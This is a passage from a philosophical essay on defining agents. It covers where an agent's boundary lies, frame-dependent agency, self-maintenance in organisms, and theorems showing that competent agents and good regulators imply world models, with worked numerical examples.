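All these methods are demanding to carry out. MEG requires the experimenter to run different policies in the system's environment, so she can't calculate it from a record of what the system did. Kenton and colleagues' simplest procedure tests whether changing one variable affects another while the rest are held fixed, and repeats the test for every combination of the rest's values. With ten yes-or-no variables, there are 90 ordered pairs and 256 settings of the other eight for each pair, which makes up to 23,040 comparisons, each taking many trials. They note that quicker procedures exist. But nobody can change how a whole economy responds to its central bank, or do the experiment on an extinct animal. In such cases the definition still specifies what would make something an agent, but we have to rely on a theory of how the system works to tell whether it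 is one.

A negative result is also hard to interpret, because Kenton and colleagues require that the system be able to find out about the change. When a person keeps turning the wrong tap, we assume she hasn't noticed the swap, and we tell her. If a beetle keeps following its old rule, either it can't adapt or the experimenter hasn't given it evidence it can use. More trials and clearer signals can reduce the doubt, but they can't remove it for an animal whose senses we understand poorly.

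The more basic complaint is that the test excludes the wrong things. Engineers who train a program by reinforcement learning often stop its learning before they use it. Kenton and colleagues say the training process is an agent but the finished program generally is not, because its policy is frozen. A frozen program that beat every human at chess would then fail the test, while our controller would pass because it has a single adjustable number.

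They would presumably answer that they are testing for responsiveness to consequences, which is different from skill. That is reasonable, but "in general" leaves room for exceptions. An engineer could give a controller a memory and train it in some rooms with heaters and others with coolers. It could then learn to test the machine and act on the result, which would let it cope with the rewiring after its training had ended. Miehling and colleagues similarly describe large language models as systems that adjust to the conversation so far while their internal parameters stay the same. In both cases, whether this counts as a new policy or as one fixed policy with a memory depends on where we say a run begins and ends.

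Organisms with fixed habits are harder to accommodate. Russell and Norvig's dung beetle carries on as usual after losing its ball, so it doesn't adapt when its actions stop working. Suppose that it normally steers its ball round every obstacle and gets it home. It would then meet Nagel's conditions, and probably Bennett's requirement that talk of wants should unify behaviour that mechanisms leave separate. If we count natural selection as part of the system, the beetles' behaviour does adapt over thousands of generations, but then the lineage is the agent. Anyone who thinks the individual beetle is an agent needs a different reason, such as that it has to keep itself alive.

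## The boundary of an agent, and systems that maintain themselves

A dung beetle, unlike a vacuum cleaner, has to keep itself alive. Several biologists and philosophers think this is what makes something an agent. To test their view, we need to know what "itself" includes.

The textbook definition presupposes a boundary between an agent and its environment but doesn't determine where that boundary lies. Sensors and actuators sit at this agent boundary, so nobody can list a system's percepts and actions without first drawing it.

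### Three lines through one robot

A delivery robot might drive along corridors and go back to a charging dock when its battery runs low. One could draw the agent's boundary around the robot's whole body, between its electronics and its motors, or around its software alone.

| Where the line falls | Percepts | Actions | What it seems to aim at |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the outer shell | Light, sound and bumps that reach the body | Rolling along, pushing doors open | Reaching the dock |
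| At the motors | The same, plus the turning of the wheels | Currents sent to the motors | Making the wheels turn at certain speeds |
| Around the software | Numbers from the camera, wheel counters and battery gauge | Numbers sent to the motor controller | Keeping the battery reading above 20 |

The robot turns around when its charge falls to 20%. If the agent's boundary is the robot's shell, the battery is inside the agent, and the turn looks like initiative because nothing outside has changed. A hungry animal similarly sets off before it has seen any food. If the boundary is drawn around the software instead, the battery reading is a percept, and the turn looks like a reflex because the agent is only responding to an input.

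Moving the boundary between agent and environment can also change which behaviour is best. Programs that learn by trial and error often make a random move to find out what it does. Suppose the robot can reach its dock in 10 steps beside a stairwell or in 14 steps well away from it. It loses one point for each step and 100 for a fall. At every step, a random-number generator has a 1% chance of making the robot swerve, which causes a fall beside the stairwell and does no harm elsewhere. If the generator is part of the agent, the best policy is to take the short route and never swerve, losing 10 points. If the generator is part of the environment, the agent can't prevent the swerves and has to allow for them. The chance of a fall on the short route is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%, so the robot loses about 19 points on average by that route and does better on the long one, where it loses 14.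 *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites a general result of this kind by the computer scientist Nan Jiang, who showed that an agent's optimal policy can depend on its boundary.

LaValle, Center and colleagues (2023), in *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering*, draw the agent's boundary further in than most people would. They define an agent as something with a physical body, but count that body as part of the external world and leave only the internal "brain" states on the agent's side. This suits their study of illusions, because many different states x of the body and its surroundings can produce the same sensor reading h(x), and a virtual-reality headset exploits this.

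Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, place the boundary at the limit of the agent's absolute control. Whatever the agent can't change at will belongs to the environment, even if it is inside the machine's casing. A robot's motors are part of the environment because a motor may stall when the software commands full speed. The circuit that computes the robot's reward is also part of the environment, since an agent that could set its own reward would have no task left. The boundary doesn't limit what the agent can know about its environment, just as someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still find it hard to solve.

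Putting an agent's boundary at the limit of its absolute control is convenient for engineers, who can usually point to the number that a program sends out. In an animal it is harder to know where to stop. A tired muscle doesn't contract as far as the nerves command, so the muscle is outside the agent. But nerves misfire too, and if absolute control means never failing, the agent shrinks to a point somewhere in the brain or vanishes. A robot's software isn't free to send any number either, because its code fixes what it sends. The convention, like the calculation of empowerment, treats the controller as if it were free. Sutton and Barto offer it only as a convention, however. They put the boundary in different places for different purposes, and accept that one robot may contain several agents with different boundaries.

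### Four choices that make up a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that agency depends on four choices, only one of which is the boundary. They adapt the account in *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009). In their version, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal or norm, and adapts its actions in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system has each of these properties depends on a choice that nothing in the system determines. Together, the four choices make up a reference frame.

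An example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holding a stick, shows how an agent's boundary can depend on what the agent is doing. If she uses the stick to tap her way along a dark path, she feels the ground through its tip, and the stick could count as part of her. If she is carrying it home for firewood, it is part of her surroundings.

The second property is being the source of an action. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, even though one could say that the wall performs the action of falling. A bird that flaps its wings, by contrast, seems to be a real source. Abel and colleagues use Kenton and colleagues' causal test to make this distinction exact. The labels that test assigns depend on which variables an observer includes.

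Abel and colleagues base their argument about goals on the familiar point that any system can be described as having some goal. Even a rock's goal could be to convince everyone who looks at it that it is a rock. An observer therefore needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from the rest, and Abel and colleagues hold that the choice of principle is arbitrary.

The last property is adaptation. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A robot that turns left at a red sign and right at a green one is adaptive by one standard, because its behaviour changes with its input, but by another it is following a fixed rule, because it always does the same thing at the same sign.

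Since an agent must have all four properties, Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a frame. They call the argument purely philosophical and say they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. The premises are only that a different choice of variables changes whether something is a source of action in some cases, and that many systems adapt by one standard and not by another. Some systems could still get the same verdict in every frame anyone would defend. A combination of frame-dependent properties also doesn't have to depend on the frame. Whether something is moving or at rest depends on the frame, but nothing is both in the same frame. If the four choices constrain each other, a stone might fail to be an agent in every frame even though it has each property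 in some frame. Abel and colleagues don't examine how the choices are connected.

### Velocity as a comparison

Even if agency depends on a frame of reference, the term could still have scientific content. Velocity also depends on a frame, yet it has content because physicists can convert one observer's description into another's. Observers in different frames also agree about many things, such as when a faster car will catch up with a slower one.

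Some of this carries over to agents. If the robot's motor delivers 90% of the commanded speed, a command for 10 turns of the wheel produces 9. Anyone who knows this ratio can convert the agent function of the software into that of the software and motor together. Observers who draw the boundary in different places also agree about the robot's path down the corridor.

But nobody has a rule for converting verdicts about agency between frames, so knowing that a system is adaptive relative to one boundary and one standard doesn't tell us whether it is adaptive relative to others. Physicists also have reasons for preferring some frames. Newton's laws hold in their simple form in a steadily moving train, but not in a braking one, where a ball rolls forward although nothing pushes it. For agency, Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and they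 suggest predictive or explanatory power as one candidate.

So "agent" still has content when it depends on a frame, provided that people state which frame they mean. But something is lost when they compare verdicts, because two researchers who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent may find, once both have stated their frames, that they no longer disagree.

### Letting the system draw the line

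Barandiaran and colleagues don't think an observer should supply the boundary. They complain that most definitions of an agent, including Russell and Norvig's, rely on undefined words such as "perception" and "action". They reduce the existing definitions to the single idea of a system doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a specific environment. They then ask what each part requires.

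Barandiaran and colleagues' first condition for agency is individuality, which requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. We may call a table, a lamp, a pen and a computer a "workplace", but only our use of them unites them. Hooks and screws hold a clock together, but what belongs to it as a clock still depends on somebody's interest in telling the time. Barandiaran and colleagues make a similar point about robots, citing the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an artifact gets its identity from the people who recognize it, while an organism has an identity of its own.

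A living cell shows what it might mean for a system to have its own identity. Its chemical reactions produce the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the ingredients of those reactions from drifting away. If either fails, so does the other. A biologist who treats the membrane as the cell's boundary is using a boundary that the cell's own chemistry maintains.

Barandiaran and colleagues also argue that leaving the boundary to an observer leads to an infinite regress. The observer is an agent too, so a second observer would have to draw the first one's boundary, and so on. This is a good objection to the view that observers bring agents into existence, but it doesn't refute Abel and colleagues, because a frame is not an observer. A car moves at 50 kilometres an hour relative to the road whether or not anyone sees it, and a robot can meet a condition relative to a boundary that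 nobody has drawn.

The second condition is interactional asymmetry. Every system exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, but an agent must be an active source of what happens between them. A cell meets this condition when it pumps ions out through its membrane, but not when it swells with water and bursts. In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues said roughly that the active side is the one that supplies the energy, and they denied that a soaring bird is active. Barandiaran and colleagues disagree. They argue that although the wind carries a gliding bird, the bird steers towards a target with slight movements of its wings, and that looks like an action. They also doubt that statistics can establish the asymmetry by showing that changes in the system come before changes outside it, partly because many such measures rely on the assumption that the pattern of influence stays the same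 over time.

The third condition, normativity, is that the system regulates its activity according to norms. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, illustrates this with the tremor of Parkinson's disease. The patient is an individual and the shaking starts inside her body, but she isn't its agent, because it comes from a malfunctioning part and does nothing to sustain her. The norm must come from the way the system is organized, not from an outsider who finds a movement useful.

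Barandiaran and colleagues combine the three conditions in their final definition of an agent as an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and thereby helps sustain itself.

### A bacterium, a thermostat, a flame and a firm

| Case | Does it keep up its own boundary? | Is it a source of activity? | Does it have norms of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes, it makes its own membrane | Yes, it spends its own energy on swimming | Yes, it steers towards food and dies without it |
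| Thermostat | No, a factory made it and its owner repairs it | Only as a switch for the heater's energy | No, the owner chooses the temperature |
| Candle flame | In part, since its heat melts and vaporizes the wax that feeds it | In part, since its hot gases rise and draw in fresh air | Doubtful |
| Firm | In part, since it replaces staff who leave | Only through the people in it | It has to pay its bills to survive, but people set its targets |

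The thermostat fails most clearly on norms. If the room gets cold, its owner is uncomfortable, but the thermostat lasts just as long.

The flame is harder to exclude. Tomczyk asks how a bacterium differs from a candle flame or a hurricane, which also hold together while exchanging energy with their surroundings. She reports the biologist Howard Pattee's answer that an autonomous system can select between alternatives, while a flame's states simply follow one another by physical law. But a bacterium's molecules obey physical laws as strictly as a flame's do, so this answer needs an account of selection that is consistent with those laws.

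Regulation alone doesn't distinguish the bacterium from the flame, because a candle does some regulating too. If the flame melts wax faster than it burns it, the pool of wax rises and covers more of the wick, and the flame shrinks. A defender of the 2009 definition could reply, as Nagel did about the marble in a bowl, that no separate part makes the correction. In the bacterium, the steering machinery can turn the cell one way or the other while its metabolism goes on as before.

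This answer excludes the flame, but it makes the norms harder to explain. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* raises the problem for a family of theories that ground goals in self-maintenance. If regulation sets an organism's goals, but the regulating parts work independently of the processes that currently keep the organism going, where do the goals come from? Bacteria swim towards some chemicals that they can't use as food. Their present need to stay alive doesn't explain why their receptors respond to those chemicals. Their ancestors' history might, but then the norm comes from natural selection rather than the individual cell's organization.

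The firm raises a different difficulty. Tomczyk argues that a group that is not alive can meet the three conditions because its members are alive. A firm can outlive everyone who founded it by hiring new people as others leave. But a registrar creates a company by entering it in a register, and a court can dissolve it. Barandiaran and colleagues say that agents must not depend on a community of other agents for their identity, though an agent may need one to develop and survive, as a child needs its parents. On these terms, a partnership that formed without paperwork and keeps going by its own efforts has a fair claim to be an agent, while a shell company that exists only in the register has no such claim.

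### Calculating a boundary

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, tries to identify entities in a simulated world from its probabilities alone. The usual model treats one fixed set of variables as the agent and another as the environment, which he considers too restrictive. A bacterium, for example, moves around and replaces its molecules. In the Game of Life, five live cells can form a "glider", which crosses the grid as cells switch on ahead of it and off behind it, so no fixed set of cells is the glider. Biehl therefore looks for patterns that extend through space and time.

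His idea is that every part of an entity makes the other parts more probable. Half an organism, for instance, is much rarer than a whole one. To measure this, he divides a pattern into parts and compares the probability of the whole with what it would be if the parts were independent:

log₂ [p(whole) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …)]

He repeats this for every way of dividing the pattern and keeps the lowest result. The pattern is an entity if that result is above zero.

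Suppose a membrane occurs in one spot of a simulated dish with probability 1/1,000, the contents of a cell also occur there with probability 1/1,000, and the two occur together with probability 1/2,000. If they were independent, they would occur together with probability 1/1,000,000. They are therefore 500 times as likely to occur together as they would be if independent, and log₂ 500 is about 9 bits, so the cell is an entity. Suppose also that a pebble lies beside the spot with probability 1/10, regardless of what the spot contains. Separating the membrane from everything else still gives about 9 bits, but separating the pebble from the cell gives log₂ 1 = 0. The lowest result is 0, so the cell and the pebble together are not an entity.

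Nobody has to draw this boundary, but somebody must choose the variables and the probabilities. The calculation also grows quickly, since there are 115,975 ways to divide ten parts into groups, and Biehl says that it isn't feasible for large systems without approximations. Soap bubbles also pass the test. Biehl accepts that they are entities but not agents, and doesn't define the goal-directedness that would separate the two. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* uses "individuality" for the ability to preserve a unity through space and time, and "self-maintenance" for the ability to change one's interactions with the environment so as to stay intact. A bubble arguably has individuality, but it doesn't change its interactions to avoid bursting.

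A better-known statistical boundary is the Markov blanket, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston has used to describe living things. A set of variables is a blanket between an inside and an outside if, once we know the state of the blanket, the outside gives no further information about the inside:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

A cell's membrane and receptors might form a Markov blanket, but critics object that almost anything has one. In a row of falling dominoes, the fifth is a blanket between the first four and the rest. A stone's outer layer is a blanket between its core and the air, if we know the layer's temperature over time. Biehl adds that Friston's 2013 version identifies a structure at one moment but doesn't determine which structure is the same one a moment later, for example after two structures collide.

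In 2018, Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed a measure closer to the idea of self-maintenance. They ask how much of the information a system has about its surroundings it needs to go on existing. To find out, they imagine removing the correlation between the system and its surroundings, while leaving each as it was, and then see what happens. They measure continued existence by how low the system's entropy stays, meaning how narrow a range of states it keeps to. A living cell stays within a narrow range that it leaves when it dies, because a dead cell may decay in many ways.

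Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right of a dish, and a bacterium always points towards it. The bacterium's direction then carries 1 bit of information about where the food is. The bacterium eats and stays alive, and if we treat "alive" as a single state, its entropy is 0. If we scramble the connection between its direction and the food, it goes the wrong way half the time, and when it does, it ends up in one of, say, eight equally likely states of decay. Its entropy is then 1 bit for whether it is alive plus ½ × 3 bits for how it has decayed, or 2.5 bits in total. Suppose the bacterium's colour also matches the dish, which is a second bit of correlation. Scrambling this doesn't affect its survival, so it needs only the 1 bit about the food to stay alive.

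A stone's temperature carries information about the air, but the stone would last as long without that information. The same is true of a thermostat, so both score close to zero. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that autonomous agents are systems with a large amount of this necessary information, and that one could look for the boundary that gives the highest amount. The candle flame is again a difficult case. If the candle may stand in any of several places, the flame's position carries information about where the candle is, and a flame that isn't at a wick goes out. If the candle always stands in the same place, there is no correlation between the two positions to scramble, so the flame scores zero. The scores differ because the observer has considered a different range of situations, even though the flame is the same.

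### Whether biologists need the word

Even if organisms draw their own boundaries, calling them agents might still be useless. What biologists could gain from the word depends on its meaning, and the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes four concepts. A minimal agent does things, as a rat does when it moves its own paw but not when an experimenter moves the paw for it. An intelligent agent, a concept from artificial intelligence, senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response. A rational agent makes consistent choices, as economists suppose consumers do, and an intentional agent acts on beliefs and desires. Beating hearts are minimal agents and the immune system is an intelligent one, so neither concept captures what is distinctive about whole organisms. Okasha thinks capturing it would require some notion of autonomy.

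He also distinguishes the claim that organisms are agents from the advice to treat them as agents when working out how their behaviour evolved. The advice may be good even if the claim is false.

James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne attack the thesis in *Biological agency: a concept without a research program* (2025). They mainly dispute the claim that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. They hold that an organism's apparent goals are either outcomes that natural selection has favoured or goals that a mind represents, which leaves nothing for agency to explain. For example, saying that an organism pursues the goal of healing a wound doesn't predict when healing will fail, whereas biologists can investigate the signals between cells that control healing. If a stem cell dies instead of developing into another kind of cell, we can't tell from its behaviour alone whether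 dying was its goal.

DiFrisco and Gawne also doubt that anyone can test whether an organism *as a whole* causes what it does. An experimenter can remove a protein from a cell or change the cell's acidity, but can't change the whole cell without changing its parts.

One of their examples is a problem for norms of self-maintenance. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season, while males kept away from females live longer. If the animal's norm is to maintain itself, mating is a malfunction, but biologists call it an adaptation because it produces offspring.

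In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball replies that DiFrisco and Gawne have made a category error. He argues that agency is something to explain, not a rival explanation. Photosynthesis consists of molecules absorbing light and passing on electrons, and melting consists of molecules breaking their bonds, but scientists don't conclude that either is unreal. Natural selection also doesn't explain everything about a behaviour it has produced. We may know that foxes evolved to chase hares without knowing whether a particular fox will chase a hare, or which way the hare will turn. That depends on hunger, danger, terrain and how the animals combine such information. Ball thinks a single theory of agency could cover both foxes and far simpler pursuers.

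The reply answers the argument that agency is unreal because it has mechanisms, but it does less to show that there is a research programme. Photosynthesis has a known chemistry and products that anyone can measure, whereas Ball describes what a theory of agency *might* aim to do. A white blood cell would also have been a better example of a simple pursuer than the one he chose, a phage, which is a virus that infects bacteria. He treats the phage as pursuing its prey, but phages cannot propel themselves and drift until they touch a bacterium. This mistake illustrates DiFrisco and Gawne's warning that people see pursuit too readily.

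Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, proposes that a scientific concept of agency must both have a place among causes and be indispensable to explanation. The second demand is harder to meet. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, defend the more modest claim that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and need less computation than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works. This makes talk of goals useful to biologists in the same way as Dennett's intentional stance, without requiring that organisms be agents in any deeper sense.

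Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, makes the much stronger claim that self-maintaining systems far from equilibrium ground a specific form of causation. To answer DiFrisco and Gawne, he would need an experiment whose result he could predict from this claim but not from ordinary chemistry and natural selection.

### The cost to engineers

Of the hard cases, only the bacterium and the person clearly meet the 2009 conditions. The stone does nothing to hold itself together, and people built and maintain the clock, the calculator, the light switch, the payroll program, the thermostat and the chess program. The delivery robot recharges itself, but it also fails because it doesn't make or repair its own parts. If its battery goes flat, it will work again once someone charges it, even a month later, whereas a bacterium that goes without energy for long enough falls apart.

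Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) welcome this result. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, they point out that organisms must find food, avoid being eaten and make their own chemical components, and conclude that machines are unlikely to develop agency of their own. They attribute any agency a machine appears to have to the people who made it. But Barandiaran and colleagues don't restrict their definition to living things, and Tomczyk expects that an artificial system that met such conditions would function just like an organism without being biologically alive.

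Engineers would need another word for nearly everything they now call an agent, including robots, chess programs and oil refinery controllers. They would also be sorting machines by a property that often doesn't affect what the machines have to do. A refinery controller that could repair its own casing would still have to open the same valves at the same temperatures.

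## Which assumptions produce the results proved about agents

An engineer designing a refinery controller would like results that hold for every controller, whether or not it can repair itself. Researchers have proved several results about "agents", and the assumptions behind each show how much follows from sensing and acting alone and how much requires something more.

### A theorem about the task

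The most familiar result concerns Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical model of tasks that involve a series of choices. At each step, the environment is in some state, and the agent takes an action and receives a reward. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its remaining value for each step of delay.

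If there are finitely many states and actions, some fixed rule that assigns one action to each state has an expected total reward at least as high as any other method, including methods that use the entire history or choose randomly.

Suppose a robot mower cuts 10 patches of lawn an hour with a sharp blade, which goes dull after an hour, and 4 patches an hour with a dull one. Sharpening takes an hour. If the blade is dull and the discount factor is 0.9, alternating between sharpening and cutting is worth

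0 + 0.9 × 10 + 0 + 0.9³ × 10 + … ≈ 47.4

while cutting with a dull blade forever is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. The best rule is therefore to cut when the blade is sharp and sharpen it when it is dull. With a discount factor of 0.5 the two figures are about 6.7 and 8, so the mower should never sharpen its blade.

A fixed rule is enough because a mower with a dull blade faces the same future whether it has been working for an hour or a year. The discount keeps the total finite and makes it easy to calculate. An engineer can start with any guess at what each state is worth and use it to calculate a better one. With a discount factor of 0.9, each round shrinks the largest error by at least 10%, so the guesses approach a single answer, just as the drug doses approached 200 milligrams.

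If the mower has to stop at noon, it should sharpen a dull blade at ten o'clock but not at eleven, so the best action depends on the time as well as the blade. The best action also depends on the true state, which an agent's percepts may not reveal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) describes a task with two states that look the same but require different actions. An agent whose action is fixed by its latest percept alone does the same thing in both states and never reaches the goal, but an agent that acts at random is certain to reach it eventually.

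In one respect the theorem covers everything that senses and acts, since no agent function can do better than the best fixed rule. But it only sets an upper limit on performance and doesn't predict how any particular machine behaves. A mower that never leaves its shed is consistent with it. The theorem is useful to designers because they can consider only the fixed rules, of which there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for a task with 10 states and 3 actions, and ignore the infinitely many other ways of choosing. As with topological spaces, the added conditions make the theorem possible, but here they restrict the tasks without narrowing the term "agent".

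### What an agent must know to cope with change

Other theorems restrict the agents by requiring competence. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider a system that makes a single decision and measure its regret, which is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of the system's own. They prove that if regret stays low under a large enough set of changes to the environment, one can infer from the system's choices how the variables that affect its utility cause one another.

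A small example shows how. Suppose a program guesses whether a simulated patient has an infection and scores a point for each correct guess. If 20% of patients are infected, it should guess "no". An experimenter now tells the program that she will infect a randomly chosen fraction q of the patients and leave the rest alone. The probability of infection becomes q + 0.2(1 − q), which reaches one half when q = 0.375, so an optimal program switches to "yes" at that point. An observer who sees the switch but doesn't know the original infection rate p can work it out:

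p = (0.5 − q)/(1 − q) = 0.125/0.625 = 0.2

The experimenter can find causes the same way. If the switching point doesn't move when she gives every patient a fever but does move when she crowds them together, then crowding causes the infection and fever doesn't.

An observer can infer less from a program that is good but not optimal. If its regret can be as high as 0.1, it may switch at any probability of infection between 45% and 55%, and the observer's estimate of p could be anything from 0.11 to 0.27. Richens and Everitt show that for small regrets the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can find low-regret policies for all these changes.

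"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" takes its notion of an agent from Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent as a system that would adapt if its actions had different consequences. Its theorem assumes much more. The system must respond well to changes in every environment variable, and to random mixtures of those changes, using only a description of what has changed. A mouse that needs a week to relearn where the cheese is may meet Kenton and colleagues' definition, but it doesn't meet this condition.

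The proof also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that its utility depends on. This assumption fits diagnosis but not driving or heating a room. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove the restriction, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, extends the proof to decisions that do affect the environment.

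### What an agent must know to pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment the same and varies the goal. The agent receives each goal as an instruction and must achieve it with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible, where δ is its maximum failure rate. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

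To see what such an agent's choices reveal, suppose a robot often pushes a door that opens on 30% of pushes. We tell it to push the door ten times, but first to turn left or right. If it turns left, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times, and if it turns right, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. The table gives the chance of success for each choice, and shows which choice the robot must make if its failure rate is at most 10% and which if it is at most 50%.

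| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | First turn if δ = 0.1 | First turn if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right | Either |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left | Either |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left | Left |

The better robot switches from right to left at r = 3, so an observer who has never seen the door can estimate that it opens about 3 times in 10. The worse robot may switch at 2, 3 or 4, which gives a rougher estimate. More pushes would help in both cases. Richens and colleagues prove that if P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, the estimate is wrong by at most

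√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Each push adds two subgoals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result, and the first turn adds one more, so fifty pushes make a goal of depth 101. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is then at most about 0.07. At depth 10,001 it is at most 0.007, and even with a robot whose failure rate is 90%, P could be estimated to within about 0.02.

An observer who repeats this for every state and action can build a world model, meaning estimated probabilities from which one could simulate the environment. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the state and chooses without randomness, but not that its preferences satisfy Savage's axioms. They point out that one might be able to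 assign beliefs and a utility function to a system that acts purely at random, which would be no evidence that it had learned anything. Here the experimenter sets the goals in advance, so one can't invent a utility function afterwards to fit the behaviour.

The theorem sets no limit on a thermostat's error because a thermostat has only one kind of goal. Its dial can set a temperature, but nobody can instruct it to leave the heater off in a room at 18 degrees. That goal is easy to achieve, but the thermostat has no chance of achieving it, so its failure rate is 1 and the formula divides by zero. The theorem also excludes a chess program that can only try to win, however well it plays, because it would fail if we asked it to lose.

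A different assumption, that the environment allows at least two actions, excludes the stone. Without it, a stone that can only give off heat as physics dictates would count as a perfect general agent, because it would achieve every goal as often as is possible with one action, making its failure rate zero.

Competence at goals about only the next step isn't enough either. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for such goals, its choices need not reveal anything definite about how likely each action is to work, because the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work.

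The theorem's general assumption is stronger than it needs to be, at least in simple cases. An agent trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The environment's transition probabilities could still be recovered from the agent with a low average error, which fell as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

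### How much the goals themselves ask

The goals in the proof are rather like questions about probabilities. An agent choosing between "at most three openings" and "more than three" is judging how often the door opens. An agent that makes such choices well has information about the door, but this result would be more surprising if it followed from delivering parcels well.

Cifuentes makes this clearer by extending the theorem to agents that choose at random and don't always see the state. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same, because an agent with these goals can move at random after its first action. Its only real decision is which option is more likely to succeed. The goals also refer to true states of the environment, so the agent may achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to the agent's percepts, the agent could be optimal without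 knowing the underlying world. He adds that a penalty for taking a long time might make the result false.

For agents that choose at random, the failure rate must be below one half. In our example, a robot that tosses a coin for its first turn succeeds half the time, whatever the door does. No robot can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the coin-tosser does at least half as well as the best possible robot without learning anything about the door.

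Cifuentes also needs fewer goals. Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes, and an optimal robot must choose between having it open on one push and having it stay shut for several pushes in a row. The chance of the door staying shut is 34% for three pushes (0.7³) and 24% for four, so the robot chooses "shut" for three pushes and "open" for four. From these two choices alone, an observer can calculate that the door opens between 28% and 32% of the time.

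In all these theorems, the model is information that an observer can extract from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say they prove nothing about whether the agent uses the model to plan. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would also satisfy their theorem.

### Whether every regulator has a model

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) made a similar claim about regulators, a much wider class that includes anything that keeps some outcome steady. According to their abstract, a regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same structure. If this meant that every good regulator contained a model in the ordinary sense, even a thermostat would have to contain one.

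Suppose water enters a shower either cold or warm, and a regulator can heat it a little or a lot. If it heats cold water a lot and warm water a little, the shower is always at 38 degrees. The regulator responds differently to cold and warm water, so someone who saw only its responses could tell which was coming in. But an overflow pipe that keeps a tank from getting too full works best if it stays open in all weather, so no one could infer the weather from its response.

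According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem shows, under strong assumptions, that a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must always respond to a given state in the same way. Conant and Ashby call this pattern of responses a model, even though the regulator may give the same response to every state. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says their paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen on a mathematics paper. He offers a modified theorem in which limiting the information available to the regulator can force it to build an internal model.

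The simplicity condition matters too. If the shower chose between two identical heaters by tossing a coin, it would keep the water just as steady, but its responses would no longer be a fixed function of the supply. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, observe that the 1970 theorem therefore doesn't cover every good regulator, despite its title.

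Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that connects being a good regulator with having a model, but they change what it means to have a model. An observer chooses a "good set" of combined states of the agent and its environment. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting point, the combined state stays in the good set forever. They prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if the observer can interpret it as having beliefs about the environment that change consistently with what it senses, and according to which its goal is always satisfied.

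For a thermostat, suppose the good set is every state with a temperature from 19 to 21 degrees. The room warms by 1 degree per step with the heater on and cools by 1 degree with it off.

| Heater | Room now | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| On | 19 degrees | The room reaches 20 and the heater stays on |
| On | 20 degrees | The room reaches 21 and the heater goes off |
| Off | 21 degrees | The room falls to 20 and the heater stays off |
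| Off | 20 degrees | The room falls to 19 and the heater comes on |

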